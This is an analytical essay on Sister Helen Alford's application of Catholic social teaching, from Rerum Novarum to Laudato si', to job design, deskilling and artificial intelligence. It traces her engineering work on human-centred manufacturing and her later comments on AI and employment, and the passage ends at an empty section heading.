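# Sister Helen Alford on AI, the future of work and human dignity in Catholic social teaching

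## Helen Alford and the Catholic teaching on work

Helen Alford is an English Dominican sister and an engineer by training. She heads the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a group of scholars who study social questions for the Catholic Church. She argues that engineers can build artificial intelligence to make human skill more productive or to take the skill out of jobs. Most development today, she argues, puts the machine at the centre and leaves society to adapt. She does not think this is inevitable. In 2023 she told Isabella de Carvalho that "we have choices", in *An interview with Sr. Helen Alford, OP*.

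People who argue about machines and jobs often confuse displacement, augmentation and deskilling. Displacement means a machine takes over work people were paid to do. Augmentation means a machine makes a person's own work more productive or better. Deskilling means an employer redesigns work so that it needs less skill. Suppose an insurer buys software that drafts replies to claims. If the software sends the replies and the clerks lose their jobs, it has displaced them. If an experienced clerk lets it handle the routine letters and spends the day on hard cases, it has augmented the clerk's work. But the insurer might also have the clerk press "approve" on two hundred drafts an hour. The clerk would still have a job, perhaps at the same salary, but almost anyone could do it. Unemployment figures would not show this deskilling, which is close to the centre of Alford's concern.

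She cares about it largely because of Catholic social teaching, the body of papal and other church teaching on economic and social life. *The Dignity of Workers in the 21st Century* (Friel, Cruddas and colleagues, 2026), a collection from an agency of the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, dates the start of this teaching to 15 May 1891, when Pope Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical, or formal papal teaching letter. Later popes have returned to its subject in their own encyclicals.

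### From manufacturing engineering to the Academy

In *Sister Helen Alford*, Mayaki (2020) reports that Alford took a degree in management engineering and then a doctorate at Cambridge. She told Cernuzio (2020) that her doctoral thesis was about the relation between people and technology. Marroni (2023), who interviewed her for the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, lists industrial placements at Michelin, BAe's civil aviation business, Johnson Matthey's catalytic converter business and Thomson-CSF, followed by periods in Japan and Korea.

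While working on that thesis, she read *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II's encyclical on work, which "captivated" her, according to *Pope names Dominican sister to lead Academy of Social Sciences* (Wooden, 2023). Michael Naughton, later her co-author, was writing his own dissertation on work at Marquette University. In *Sister Helen Alford & Michael Naughton*, the two recall that the encyclical helped them connect theology with manufacturing engineering and business, fields that their colleagues mostly kept apart. This led to a book for business students, *Managing as if Faith Mattered*, and a set of principles for designing factory jobs.

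Alford joined the Dominicans after her doctorate and has taught since the mid-1990s at the Angelicum, the order's university in Rome. She was dean of its social sciences faculty from 2001 to 2013 and became dean again in 2021. Pope Francis made her a member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences on 4 September 2020, and the Vatican announced her appointment as its president on 1 April 2023. GCatholic's directory entry for the academy lists her as president with no end date.

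John Paul II founded the Academy in 1994. Its statutes, quoted in the Vatican's profile of the pontifical academies, give it the task of promoting the social, economic, political and legal sciences "in the light of the social doctrine of the Church". According to the Max Planck Institute's *Christoph Engel has been appointed member of the Pontifical Academy*, the scholars supply material that the Church can use in developing its teaching, and they study how that teaching works in practice. The Academy has between 20 and 40 members. Existing members elect new ones, whom the pope then appoints. Members have included the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Jeffrey Sachs. The pope can ask the members to study a topic, but they also decide their own programme.

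The Academy's president does not speak for the pope. The pope appoints the president, who reports directly to him, as Exaudi's *Jeffrey Sachs Named to Academy Social Sciences* notes. But the Academy is autonomous under its statutes, according to the National Catholic Reporter, and its work is research and advice. Popes teach through their own documents, so Catholics can weigh Alford's interview comments on chatbots and jobs as the views of a well-placed scholar. She still follows the papal agenda closely. She told de Carvalho that Francis was the Academy's "number one source" and that its members should support the topics he wanted to pursue.

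### *Rerum Novarum*: wages, property and unions

In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII wrote about workers who had lost the protection of the old guilds, with nothing to replace it. He said in paragraph 3 that a few very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". He spent much of the letter arguing against the socialists' proposal to end private property. In paragraph 5, he reasoned that a worker who saves part of his wages and buys a plot of land has only changed the form of those wages, so abolishing private land would mean taking his pay.

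Leo was just as firm with employers who argued that a wage is fair whenever both sides agree to it. In paragraphs 43 to 45 he replied that labour is both personal and necessary. If it were only personal, a worker could sell his labour for as little as he liked, because his strength belongs to him. But the poor have no other way to stay alive, so a man who accepts harsh terms out of necessity, or for fear of something worse, is a "victim of force and injustice" even if he agreed to them. A just wage must at least support a frugal worker. Leo hoped workers would earn enough to keep their families in comfort, save and become owners, which would narrow the gulf between the classes. He also defended workers' associations, and held in paragraph 51 that people have a natural right to form them.

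These demands rest on the idea of the common good, the shared conditions in which all members of a community can flourish. It differs from a national total of wealth or happiness, which can rise while some people become worse off. Leo wrote in paragraph 33 that it would be irrational for a state to neglect one portion of its citizens and favour another. Alford told Catholic News Service in 2020 that people who promote the common good are not simply being altruistic, because they are also recognising their own ties to others and need for them. She criticises present-day AI on similar grounds, because one group benefits and everyone else has to change to fit.

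Leo XIII did address the work itself. In paragraph 20 he condemned employers who misuse people "as though they were things in the pursuit of gain", and in paragraph 36 he allowed the law to step in where conditions were "repugnant to their dignity as human beings". But he objected mostly to long hours, exhausting loads and children working in factories. He did not ask whether anything is wrong with a mindless job that is safe, properly paid and moderate in its hours.

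### *Laborem Exercens*: the worker before the machine

Automation and the microprocessor had reached the factory by the time John Paul II wrote *Laborem Exercens* (1981), and he cited experts who expected changes as large as those of the industrial revolution. To think about these changes, he distinguished two dimensions of work. The objective dimension (section 5 of the Vatican's text) is what work produces and the tools and techniques it uses, such as the harvest, the tractor and the computer. The subjective dimension (section 6) is the person who works, and what working does to that person. Alford (2001), in *Job Design in the Perspective of Laborem Exercens*, mostly numbers the sections differently, so her number 11 is the Vatican's section 3.

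John Paul II put the subjective dimension of work first. Ancient societies left manual labour to slaves because they judged people by the kind of work they did. He argued that Christians had grounds to reject this, since Jesus, whom they worship, spent most of his life at a carpenter's bench. He held that work has dignity because a person does it, and concluded that work is "for man" and not man "for work".

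Because a street sweeper has the same worth as a surgeon, it matters how the job affects the sweeper, and equal dignity is no excuse for leaving dull jobs as they are. In section 9, John Paul II says that through work a person should become "more a human being", and that work can instead degrade people by damaging their dignity and their standing as subjects who act and decide.

In section 12 he sets out the priority of labour over capital, the principle that human work ranks above the equipment and money used in production. He gives two reasons: people are the primary cause of whatever a workplace produces, while equipment is only an instrument, and the equipment is itself the product of earlier human work. In section 13 he calls labour and capital inseparable, so the principle does not make workers and owners natural enemies. In section 14 he looks to arrangements such as profit-sharing,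 worker participation in management and joint ownership. He does not think nationalising factories would settle the matter, because state managers can also treat workers as instruments. Alford applied the principle to the shop floor, where she took it to mean that engineers should fit the equipment to the workers.

The passage that bears most directly on AI is in section 5. John Paul II wrote that technology is the worker's ally when it "facilitates his work, perfects, accelerates and augments it". He warned that it can become almost an enemy, because mechanisation can "supplant" workers by taking away their satisfaction and any incentive to creativity and responsibility, deprive many of them of their previous employment, or reduce a person to the machine's slave. Only the second of these harms is displacement, and the other two happen to people who keep their jobs.

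### *Laudato si'*: who decides what technology is for

In paragraph 107 of *Laudato si'* (2015), Francis argued that technical products are not neutral, because they shape how people live and what they can do, often in ways that suit powerful groups. Their effects therefore depend on more than whether employers use them well or badly. A decision that looks purely technical can be a decision about what kind of society to have. Francis's main subject was the environment, but he traced the damage there to what he called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating technical control and gain as the measure of everything. In paragraph 109 he added that the economy accepts every technical advance for profit, regardless of what it may do to people.

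Francis expressed two views on how much choice people have over technology. In paragraph 108 he wrote that its internal logic is so strong that using it as a mere instrument is "nowadays inconceivable". In paragraph 112 he insisted that people are free to limit and direct it, and gave as one example cooperatives of small producers that adopt less polluting methods. Alford builds on the second view, but she also uses Francis's diagnosis. She told de Carvalho that the "technocratic mindset" Francis had in mind is making as much money as possible, regardless of the harm to anyone else.

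Francis followed John Paul II, whom he cites, in his teaching on work. He wrote in paragraph 127 that work should be a setting for personal growth, in which people are creative, plan for the future, develop their talents and relate to others. In paragraph 128 he wrote that technological progress should not "increasingly replace human work", because work is part of the meaning of life and a path to fulfilment. For the same reason, he regarded financial help for the poor as a provisional remedy; the real aim was to give them a dignified life through work. Friel and colleagues likewise consider AI beneficial in many ways but not a means of replacing human beings.

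On Francis's account, an employer who replaces staff with machines to cut costs is responsible for more than the workers' lost income, and a generous redundancy payment would not make up for the rest. He also called business a noble vocation, and he says in paragraph 114 of Laudato Si' that nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age.

### A fair wage for a bad job

A warehouse worker might earn well above the local rate, belong to a union and go home after eight hours, but still have to follow instructions from a headset about which shelf to walk to, which hand to use and how many seconds she has. If she finds a quicker route, she isn't allowed to take it.

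Her employer passes Leo XIII's tests on pay, hours and association. John Paul II's are harder to pass. In section 15, he wrote that people at work want not only due pay but also a share in "responsibility and creativity" at their own workbench. He also warned of the worker who feels like "a cog in a huge machine", though he was writing about excessive bureaucratic centralisation, not production lines. Section 5 fits the warehouse better, because the worker has become an instrument of the equipment, which reverses the order John Paul II set between people and things.

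Alford concluded in her 2001 paper that the harm such a job does "cannot be resolved or undone by paying someone well", and she gave Henry Ford's five-dollar day as an example of good pay that could not compensate for degrading work. She also wrote that *Laborem Exercens* makes it very clear that job design is, if anything, more important than good pay. But in section 19 of the encyclical, John Paul II says that there is no more important way of securing a just relationship between worker and employer than pay, and he calls the just wage the "key means" of checking whether an economic system is just, though not the only one. His text supports her claim that good pay is not enough, but not her ranking of job design above pay.

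The worker herself may prefer the money, and it is not obvious that anyone else should overrule her. Alford grants that many people take unfulfilling jobs for the pay and that the poorest often have no alternative, but she thinks they would leave if they felt they could. Her case depends on the belief that work shapes the people who do it. Alford and Naughton say that workers "produce themselves" as they make things, so a job with no room for judgement stunts the person who does it. As evidence, they cite the everyday experience that people in different kinds of jobs tend to have different traits. This is weak evidence, since people with different traits also choose different jobs.

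John Paul II wrote in section 1 that it is not for the Church to analyse scientifically what new technology will do to society. A Catholic can use the encyclicals to say what is wrong with the warehouse job, but needs engineers and economists to find out whether employers are creating more jobs like it.

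## Designing factory jobs around the worker, 1981 to 2001

Soon after Alford began her studies at Cambridge, she came across, more or less by chance, an essay by the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock that Marroni writes would change her life. Rosenbrock had started out in post-war industry and later founded the Control Systems Centre at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST) (Glover, 2020, *Publications from Howard Harry Rosenbrock*). He was a major figure in automatic control, so he was criticising his own profession.

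Rosenbrock (1981), in *Engineers and the work that people do*, used the example of a plant making electric light bulbs in 1979. The plant was quite new and measured about 30 feet by 10, with a chain conveyor carrying the glass parts around it. He found it noisy and the room drab, but conditions otherwise not unpleasant. It made 800 bulbs an hour, or one every four and a half seconds. In Marroni's account of the essay, the women there repeated a single movement every three and a half seconds. The figures don't quite match, but at either pace the job made almost no use of what a worker knew. Marroni describes the alternative as using the workers' skills rather than their time.

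Cooley (1987) explains in *Human Centred Systems* that Rosenbrock saw the same choice in engineers' own work. A software developer can break design work into a sequence of simple choices that somebody with less training can make, or can give experienced designers better tools. Rosenbrock called one common version of the deskilling approach "a loss of nerve, a loss of belief in human abilities". He built a tool of the other kind for control engineers. The computer did the calculations and drew displays that the designer used to judge how stable a control system was, how fast it responded and how much disturbances affected it. If the result was poor, the designer could see from the displays how to improve it. Rosenbrock's work proved that such a tool was possible, but not that firms would find it cheaper.

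Cooley, who worked at the Greater London Enterprise Board, thought deskilling had already reached the office. Architects using a building-design package called HARNESS could only arrange elements already in the software, which Cooley compared to playing with Lego. Some local-authority architects told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work, because employers thought they had lost their skills. This account is second-hand, and nobody had measured the architects' skills, but the employers' belief hurt their careers whether or not it was correct.

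Alford addressed this problem in her 1992 doctoral thesis, *Cellular Manufacturing, Business Integration and Humanisation of Work*. A manufacturing cell is a small production unit in which a group of workers has its own equipment. Designers who want to protect skill tend to favour cells because the group can make some of its own decisions and take responsibility for the results. At a conference in Rome in 2001, she connected this engineering work with John Paul II's encyclical.

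### Five points from *Laborem Exercens*

In *Job Design in the Perspective of Laborem Exercens*, Alford draws five points from the encyclical. She starts with its broad definition of work as any purposeful human activity, which for her includes children's play. Her next point is that work is a basic part of human life and a duty. Through it people support themselves, contribute to the arts and sciences, and raise cultural and moral standards.

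Her third point is that work bears a person's "signature", in that it partly reveals and partly shapes who the worker is. The fourth comes from God's command to human beings in Genesis to subdue the earth. Alford reads this as a call to exercise "dominion" over things by working on them, which includes discovering and understanding them. Her last point is that technology is a set of instruments for people to use, but some people can use it to dominate others.

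Alford applies this to factory work by connecting the signature to dominion. Workers can leave a personal mark on a job only if they have some freedom in how they do it, so a designer should ask how much freedom the job gives them. Some jobs give little. People building cars work to somebody else's design, and Alford accepts that this limits how visible their signature can be. But two machinists can still run the same job differently and take pride in how they did it.

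The fourth point rests on scripture, so a reader who does not accept Genesis has no reason to accept it in that form. The practical demand for discretion can be justified without scripture, since the secular engineers whose work Alford went on to discuss had reached much the same demand through psychology and industrial sociology.

She found that businesses mostly did the opposite, with engineers choosing the machines and then fitting people into the gaps between them. She called this designing jobs "technocentrically". *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work* (Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett, 1988) uses the word "restwork", from the German *Restarbeit*, for the tasks left for people once engineers have automated everything they can.

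### Taylor and the reengineers

Alford blamed much of this on Taylorism, Frederick Taylor's system of analysing and timing tasks, in which managers planned the work and workers carried it out. As a young machinist at the Midvale Steel Works, Taylor held back his own output because of the way the piecework system paid him. He saw that managers did not know how long jobs should take. After his promotion to gang boss, he fought the men over output for three years, then looked for a method that would settle the matter "scientifically". He would divide each job into parts and time each part at the quickest speed that did not harm the worker. A Rate Fixing Department would then set the pay to match. Cooley quotes Taylor's view that any improvement a workman made to his instructions was fatal to success.

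Alford gives Taylor some credit. He did not want to split up every task, and in 1903 he advised combining some of them into a "large day's work" for above-average pay. He also wanted workers and owners to think about enlarging their joint surplus before fighting over how to divide it. Taylor lived through slumps and bankruptcies, and Alford allows that a firm in real danger may put its survival ahead of everything else, but only temporarily and in order to get out of danger. She objects that Taylor made this emergency exception the normal rule. He treated the firm only as a generator of wealth, so some people became a "pair of hands" and others became controls for those hands.

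She also claims that most manufacturing jobs in the world, and probably most paid jobs of any kind, follow a modified form of Taylorism. She cites two books but gives no figures, so the claim is better read as an engineer's impression than as a finding.

By the 1990s, fashionable management advice had moved away from narrow specialisms. *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), by Michael Hammer and James Champy, told firms to organise work around whole processes instead. Their followers talked about teamwork, broader jobs and giving workers more responsibility. Alford thought these techniques very helpful, but she distrusted the reason for adopting them. She found that the book's goal was repeatedly to cut costs by 30% or something similar. She argued that the same consultants would recommend fragmented jobs if those became more profitable.

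She cannot know what Hammer and Champy would have done, but her argument doesn't depend on it. A manager who broadens jobs only because it is profitable has no reason to keep them broad when it stops being profitable, so a worker may have a good job for years without having any claim to it.

Alford's argument is also awkward for her own side. Rauner and colleagues also promised that flexible, skilled work could raise productivity in the long term, and in a note Alford lists efficiency among the assumptions of the human-centred school. Advocates who want firms to adopt humane technology will naturally say that it is profitable. Alford's view allows this, provided profit isn't the reason the firm respects its workers. But a firm that loses money by keeping good jobs still has to compete with firms that don't keep them, and apart from the emergency exception she says little about this problem.

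### A European project on human-centred manufacturing

Alford examined the alternative of human-centred technology, which engineers design to use and extend workers' skills and to leave workers in control. Its main test was project 1217 of ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. Murphy (1989), in *The ESPRIT Project*, describes it as a three-year project to make components for computer-integrated manufacturing that would get the best from human skill alongside leading-edge machinery. In this kind of manufacturing, linked computers handle design, planning and production. Cooley reports that the project had nine partners in three countries, with Danish teams working on design, German teams on planning and British teams on manufacturing.

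The partners demonstrated their work at three sites, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Rolls-Royce's plant at Leavesden had a turning cell with its own controller. The cable and electronics company BICC set up a small cell making electrical connectors at a factory near Portsmouth, and the University of Bremen showed software for scheduling work on the shop floor. The design group also wrote a program that let people sketch a part by hand, discuss it and send the finished drawing to a computer-aided design system.

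CORDIS reports that the project identified areas where human skill could be more effective than conventional automation, but gives no figures for output or cost. CORDIS also warns that a firm installing such a system for the first time would need significant changes in its organisation, culture, training and finance. Several partners expected to sell products based on the work during 1990.

Rauner and colleagues set out six dimensions of work to help engineers think about a job as a whole. For each dimension, the designer compares what the job imposes on the worker with the freedom it leaves them.

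| Dimension | What the job imposes | What room the worker has |
|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Deadlines and outside time pressure | Planning one's own time |
| Space for movement | Movement the task requires | Moving about for other reasons |
| Social relations | Required communication, with whom and when | Talk not directly tied to the task |
| Responsibility and control flexibility | The responsibility placed on the worker | Deciding how to manage it |
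| Qualification | The ability the task requires | Learning from the task |
| Stress control | Physical and mental pressure | Control over that pressure |

They also graded each dimension from most to least restrictive. At the bottom of the scale for time, a fixed rhythm sets the worker's pace. Near the top, a workshop might get a batch of orders and, say, fourteen days to complete them, and organise its own time, including maintenance and repairs. The dimensions affect each other, since a worker who has to be back at the machine in four seconds gains little from permission to walk across the shop floor.

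Rauner and colleagues thought a good system lets workers adjust how much flexibility they have, because people differ in ability and change as they learn. They did not want to give everybody the same enriched job.

### The lathe that a machinist could overrule

The designers used seven criteria for the interface between worker and machine, which J. Martin Corbett, one of Rauner's co-authors, had published in a 1985 article on a computer-controlled lathe. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. On a traditional lathe, a skilled turner guides the tool by hand. On a conventional computer-controlled lathe, Cooley explains, a programmer describes the shape in points, lines and surfaces and converts that description into tool movements. The program then contains the turner's knowledge, and the turner may be left only to mind the machine.

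Alford illustrates the criteria with a lathe system developed at UMIST. Suppose a machinist has to use it to cut a groove in a shaft. Machinists think of this job as turning the shaft down and then grooving it, rather than as geometry, so the system has commands such as TURN and GROOVE and prompts for the details of each cut. Corbett called this compatibility. The machinist has new things to learn, but they build on what he or she already knows.

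The next two criteria are transparency and minimum shock. Transparency means that the machinist should be able to see what functions the computer is performing, and minimum shock means that the machine should do nothing the machinist could not have predicted from the information available. Otherwise the machinist is nominally in charge of the lathe but cannot control it.

Then the cut goes wrong. The metal might be harder than usual, or the sound might be off in a way that an experienced turner notices but could not easily put into a program. Under disturbance control, the machinist handles uncertain tasks like this, with the software in support. Under the fallibility criterion, the machinist should also be able to override the computer's data, rather than having to stand by while the machine does the wrong thing.

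Error reversibility means catching a serious mistake before it happens. If the planned cut needs more power than the lathe has, the system warns the machinist before the program runs. Machinists can then try another method without worrying about wrecking the workpiece or the machine. The last criterion, operating flexibility, means that the software should still help a machinist who changes method.

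Alford extended most of these criteria from the single machine to the cell. Workers should understand what management is doing as well as what the lathe is doing. Minimum shock becomes a duty to keep employees informed, so that they aren't surprised by changes the firm could have warned them about. She admits that error reversibility is harder to extend, and suggests that managers could help a group to experiment while keeping it from mistakes it can't undo. She cites both her thesis and Corbett's article for this material, and the extensions probably come from the thesis.

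A lathe built this way still displaces some labour if it works faster, but it changes the work of the person who stays. Cooley described an even more direct method, in which the machinist "cuts" the part on a screen with a crank or joystick and the computer records the movements. He complained that large corporations and funding bodies had shown no enthusiasm for it, and blamed politics rather than technology. He may have been right, but he didn't compare costs, and a firm could have rejected the method for ordinary commercial reasons.

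### What the designers could not settle

Alford acknowledged that engineers throughout the ESPRIT project found the dimensions and criteria hard to apply. They were used to numerical specifications rather than terms such as "degree of freedom of communication". The teams tried to help by using scenarios that described a whole factory as it might look with the greatest possible flexibility, and by bringing in social scientists and users. The engineers found this only partly satisfactory. Engineers and users also had different experiences and technical vocabularies, and the project ended without clearly resolving this problem.

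Rauner and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem. They called human-centredness "ultimately a subjective concept" that designers could not easily turn into working criteria. They thought the affected workers should have a say in what it means, but recognised that those workers may want different things.

Testing a prototype on workers also has problems, which Rauner and colleagues describe by drawing on Rosenbrock. Workers in a laboratory may not know enough about the specifications to argue with the designers. They also don't face the real pay system or production pressure, and they may behave differently because researchers are paying attention to them. Rauner and colleagues recommended involving users over several years instead of in one or two meetings. The advice is sensible, but following it would make the human-centred route slower and probably more expensive than buying a standard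 machine.

Alford herself objected that the school had no adequate theory of the common good. It wanted each member of a work group to develop, and it hoped that consultation and democracy would resolve any conflict between them. She thought a group also depends on "self-giving", meaning that people regularly have to give something up, or do more than their share, for it to work at all. If nobody says so, the sacrifice tends to fall on whoever is least able to refuse.

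Her example is a less skilled member of a cell. The group has simple but necessary tasks, and he is the obvious person to do them. While he does them he learns nothing new, so he remains the obvious person. This arrangement may be right for a while. But the group believes it exists to develop all its members, and if he says he isn't developing, the others take it as a personal attack. Neither he nor they have the words to say he is making a sacrifice, so they can't discuss whether it has gone on too long.

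It is a good example, because a cell could score well on all six dimensions and still treat one member this way. It's less clear that the cell needs a theory of self-giving. A rota for the dull tasks, or a guaranteed day a week of training, would help him more directly, and a union could negotiate either. Talk of sacrifice can also help to keep him where he is, if his colleagues thank him and then give him the same tasks again. Alford's point is most useful as a demand that the group admit who is making the sacrifice. She gives no example of a real group in which this happened, or in which the language of self-giving put it right.

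### Good pay, bad jobs and a future with less paid work

Alford denied that good pay makes up for a degrading job, rejecting an approach that goes back beyond Henry Ford to Adam Smith. Smith had warned that endlessly repetitive work makes people stupid, and suggested education outside work as a remedy. Alford thought this sort of compensation "more insidious" than plain bad treatment, because a firm could pay well and hand out shares while leaving the work as insulting as before. In *Managing as if Faith Mattered* (2001), she and Naughton called humane job design "the acid test" of whether an organisation pursues the common good. They argued that a firm's other virtues, including fair wages, are not secure without humane job design.

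Many workers would still choose the pay, perhaps because they have rent due and children to feed. Alford replies that they would leave if they felt able to, but that shows little, since almost anyone would take a better job at the same wage. She offers no way to decide how much pay a worker should give up for more interesting work, which is the hard question.

She could have replied better with Leo XIII's argument that a worker's consent does not make a starvation wage just. By the same reasoning, a worker's willingness to take a mindless job does not show that the employer was right to design it that way. The parallel is imperfect because we can estimate what a family needs to live on, while people differ widely in how much challenge they want from a job. This variation is a reason to give workers choices about how they work, as Rauner and colleagues proposed, rather than set one standard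 of fulfilling work for everybody.

At the end of her paper, Alford turned from the quality of jobs to their number. She wrote that if technological trends continued, money-making enterprises would need "fewer and fewer people". She said this would free people for work that industrial society neglects, such as caring for children and the sick, helping immigrants to settle, supporting their communities and making art. She also mentioned long retreats for prayer. She thought a basic income, a regular payment that does not depend on having a job, would make this more likely, and referred readers to another conference paper, by Sean Healy and Brigid Reynolds, for the details.

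She gave no date or numbers, so the forecast is hard to test. The forecast also led her to qualify the encyclical's claim that work is the key to the whole social question. She noted that the popes had made work a major theme only after industrialisation, and that it might become less central to their teaching on the economy if most people no longer got their income from it. Work would still matter to the people doing it. A daughter who lived on a basic income and looked after her father would be working in John Paul II's sense. She would have plenty of room to put her own signature on the work, though there would be no employer to redesign the job.

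## From factory machines to AI, 2017 to 2024

On 18 May 2017, Alford gave a talk in Rome to the Centesimus Annus Foundation, a Vatican body that promotes Catholic social teaching among business people. She was more interested in how digital technology might change the way people see themselves and one another than in whether robots would take people's jobs, which she said little about even though newspapers were full of stories about robots.

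She began with industrialization, the last change of this size. Farm workers had been used to busy and slack seasons, and factories put them on fixed shifts. People learned to look for the cause when a machine broke down and to fix it. According to the dictionary she consulted, English had no word for "unemployment" until 1888. Catholic social teaching began during this upheaval, so she thought it could deal with another one. She admitted that it might not be fully prepared, because it had developed around industrial technology.

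### People as bundles of data

Alford relied on Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, for her account of the new upheaval. Floridi calls the environment of information, online and offline, the "infosphere". He thinks people who live in it may come to see themselves as "inforgs", or informational organisms. An inforg is an ordinary person, not a cyborg, who has come to think of herself in terms of information because so much of her life depends on it.

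Alford worried that because digital spaces are artificial and easy to alter, businesses can arrange them to make money from the people inside. She warned that we might lose sight of each person's individuality and see only a type of customer or worker, known through stand-ins such as a LinkedIn profile or a number of likes. If a delivery firm ranks its drivers by a reliability score, for example, a manager who looks only at the score can't tell a driver who misses shifts because her mother is ill from one who can't be bothered to turn up.

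She offered no evidence that digital technology had made this problem worse, and employers sorted people into types long before computers. But a low score can count against a worker at every firm that uses the same software, while a foreman's low opinion usually affects the worker in only one factory.

Alford gave Catholic social teaching three tasks in the digital age: to engage with the new technology where it helps people, to resist what is evil in it, and to be present in society. Her best examples of engagement were worker-owned businesses. Trebor Scholz, a professor at the New School in New York, had described taxi cooperatives in Europe and the United States whose drivers owned the firm and had designed their own apps. Uber, meanwhile, was arguing in courts around the world that its drivers were not employees. Alford also mentioned that Twitter's shareholders were about to vote on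 turning the company into a cooperative owned by its users. She did not expect the motion to pass, and it failed.

She connected these cooperatives with a change in attitudes to property. Digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others, so people find it harder to think of them as private property. Leo XIII had defended private property partly because it gave workers' families some security. Alford thought that easily shared goods might draw attention to the other half of the teaching, that property should serve everyone.

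Ownership is different from job design, though. Unlike Uber's drivers, drivers who own their app can vote to change how it assigns fares. But they still have to compete with Uber on price, and they might vote for an app that dictates every turn because it saves fuel.

By resistance, Alford meant defending the person as a unique individual with a body, including against what Francis called the technocratic paradigm. She thought neuroscience and genetics could help, because they suggest that people are born with moral capacities that they and their circumstances then shape. By presence, she meant taking part in public debate. She said industrial society had trained people to produce a great deal of technology but had not produced as much ethical reflection on it. She suggested that Catholic social teaching might have more influence in the digital age than before.

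### Two paths for technology

Alford turned to jobs in a September 2020 interview with Cernuzio. She called the development of AI fundamental to an economy that serves human purposes, and she did not want to repeat the cliché that it is bad for employment. Cernuzio pointed out that a robot had just written an opinion piece for *The Guardian*, which had alarmed several journalists. Alford replied that people decide the direction technology takes and should use it to encourage employment. She said they would need motivation, conviction and incentives for the right policies.

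In 2001 she had forecast that businesses would need fewer and fewer people. She did not say in 2020 whether she had changed her mind. The two statements are compatible, because the forecast assumed that existing trends would continue, and in 2020 she was describing what people could do instead. But anyone who heard only the 2020 interview would think she was much more relaxed about job losses.

She gave the fullest version of her argument in 2023, after her appointment as president of the Academy, when de Carvalho asked how the Church analyses AI. In outline, it runs as follows:

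1. People create technology, as they create culture. They do not discover it, as scientists discover the principles of nature.
2. Technology can therefore develop along either a technocentric or a human-centred path.
3. In the Industrial Revolution inventors built machines of both kinds, and investors backed the technocentric kind.
4. AI has followed the same path because investors have not put money into the alternative.
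5. People can therefore change its direction.

The opening premise is true, but it isn't enough to support Alford's argument. Engineers choose what to build, but not whether it will work or what it will cost. A human-centred version of a machine might be possible but slower, or too expensive for anyone to buy. She responds with the historical example of two spinning machines that she says were equally productive. If she is right, investors could have chosen the machine that used skill without losing any output.

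The conclusion also needs more support. Mill owners backed the machine that suited them, and today's investors may have an equally strong interest in doing the same. Alford knows this. She told de Carvalho that if Mark Zuckerberg asked his engineers for an interface that made a profit and also enhanced human dignity, they could build one, but nobody had given them that objective. She said many engineers were leaving because they disliked what they saw, while others stayed for the strong economic incentives, despite seeing what social media did to their own children.

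She proposed that the Church offer people a different vision, so that they "could change the parameters to design technology differently". This might well persuade an engineer who is already uneasy, but it is less likely to persuade an investor who profits from the present design, unless laws, unions or customers make a different design profitable.

### Doctors, chatbots and jobs

Alford thought some AI was already on the better path, such as expert systems that help doctors diagnose illness more effectively. These programs apply specialist knowledge, traditionally written down as rules, to particular cases. She called AI "fantastic" wherever people have to gather a lot of information to reach the best result, and compared it to steam power, which lifted loads too heavy for human or animal muscle.

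But a diagnostic program can support skill in one hospital and replace it in another. In the first, a doctor examines the patient and forms a view before checking it against the program's suggestion. In the second, a doctor has four minutes per patient and must justify every disagreement with the program in writing, so after a year or two she stops disagreeing. The criteria Alford set out for lathes in 2001 would distinguish between these hospitals, because they include whether the user can see what the computer is doing and overrule it. Alford did not bring these criteria into the interview or say how a chatbot would have to differ from existing ones to count as human-centred.

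De Carvalho asked about chatbots that could write articles and contracts. Alford answered that every major technology, including steam, electricity and information technology, had destroyed some jobs and created others. She thought AI would probably have similarly broad effects. She accepted that studies contained "quite pessimistic projections" about jobs, but hoped that people could redirect AI towards making skill more productive.

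This is a fair summary of the history, but it leaves out how many jobs disappear, how many new ones there are, and who gets them. For example, a weaver's daughter who loses her work in Suffolk gains nothing if the new job is in Manchester and goes to another family's son.

### Solidarity and a pause

Alford sounded more worried in a podcast for the Catholic bishops of England and Wales (CBCEW). It was very probably released on 11 December 2024, the date given in the episode list for CBCEW's *Catholic News*. She said that AI continues a kind of technology, dominant since the Industrial Revolution, that "takes the skills out of people's jobs, and can take jobs away from people". AI even seemed to be removing people from governance and intellectual work, according to CBCEW's *President of Pontifical Academy says Artificial Intelligence has to serve humans*.

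She borrowed the phrase "adversarial technology" for this from "another thinker in this field", whom she did not name. The phrase makes the conflict between technology and workers plainer than "technocentric" does, since "technocentric" could describe an engineer who had simply forgotten about the workers. She expected rich technology entrepreneurs to accuse her of opposing technological development, and answered that she wanted "another kind of development".

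Alford thought the world already had enough ethical frameworks for AI, including those from the European Union and UNESCO, but that people had to make sure companies followed them. "That's where the solidarity comes in", she said. In her 2017 talk, she had described solidarity in Leo XIII's time as workers joining together, or joining with employers, to confront problems. For AI, this might mean, for example, that a union refuses to accept software that secretly scores its members, and strikes if the employer installs it anyway.

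She did not go into that sort of detail on the podcast. Solidarity alone cannot enforce anything, so somebody has to inspect the software and have the power to fine the company or stop the work. Solidarity could help bring this about, since workers and voters who act together can demand inspectors and back them against a powerful firm.

By the end of 2024 Alford also favoured a pause in AI development, which she thought would be "a very good thing" insofar as society used the time to understand AI better and to engage with it. She had taken no side in 2023, when de Carvalho asked about an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a moratorium on AI research. Instead, she had talked about the discussions in the Vatican and the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 document from the Pontifical Academy for Life that Microsoft and other companies had signed.

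Her reasons were partly economic. She drew on twentieth-century advocates of a human-centred economy, who held that growth is not an end in itself and should work with human beings. She did not say how long a pause should last, which work should stop or who would make companies comply. By her own account of the problem, a pause alone would not be enough, because companies that resumed with the same investors and objectives would go back to building the same kind of AI.

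### Crompton's mule and Roberts's

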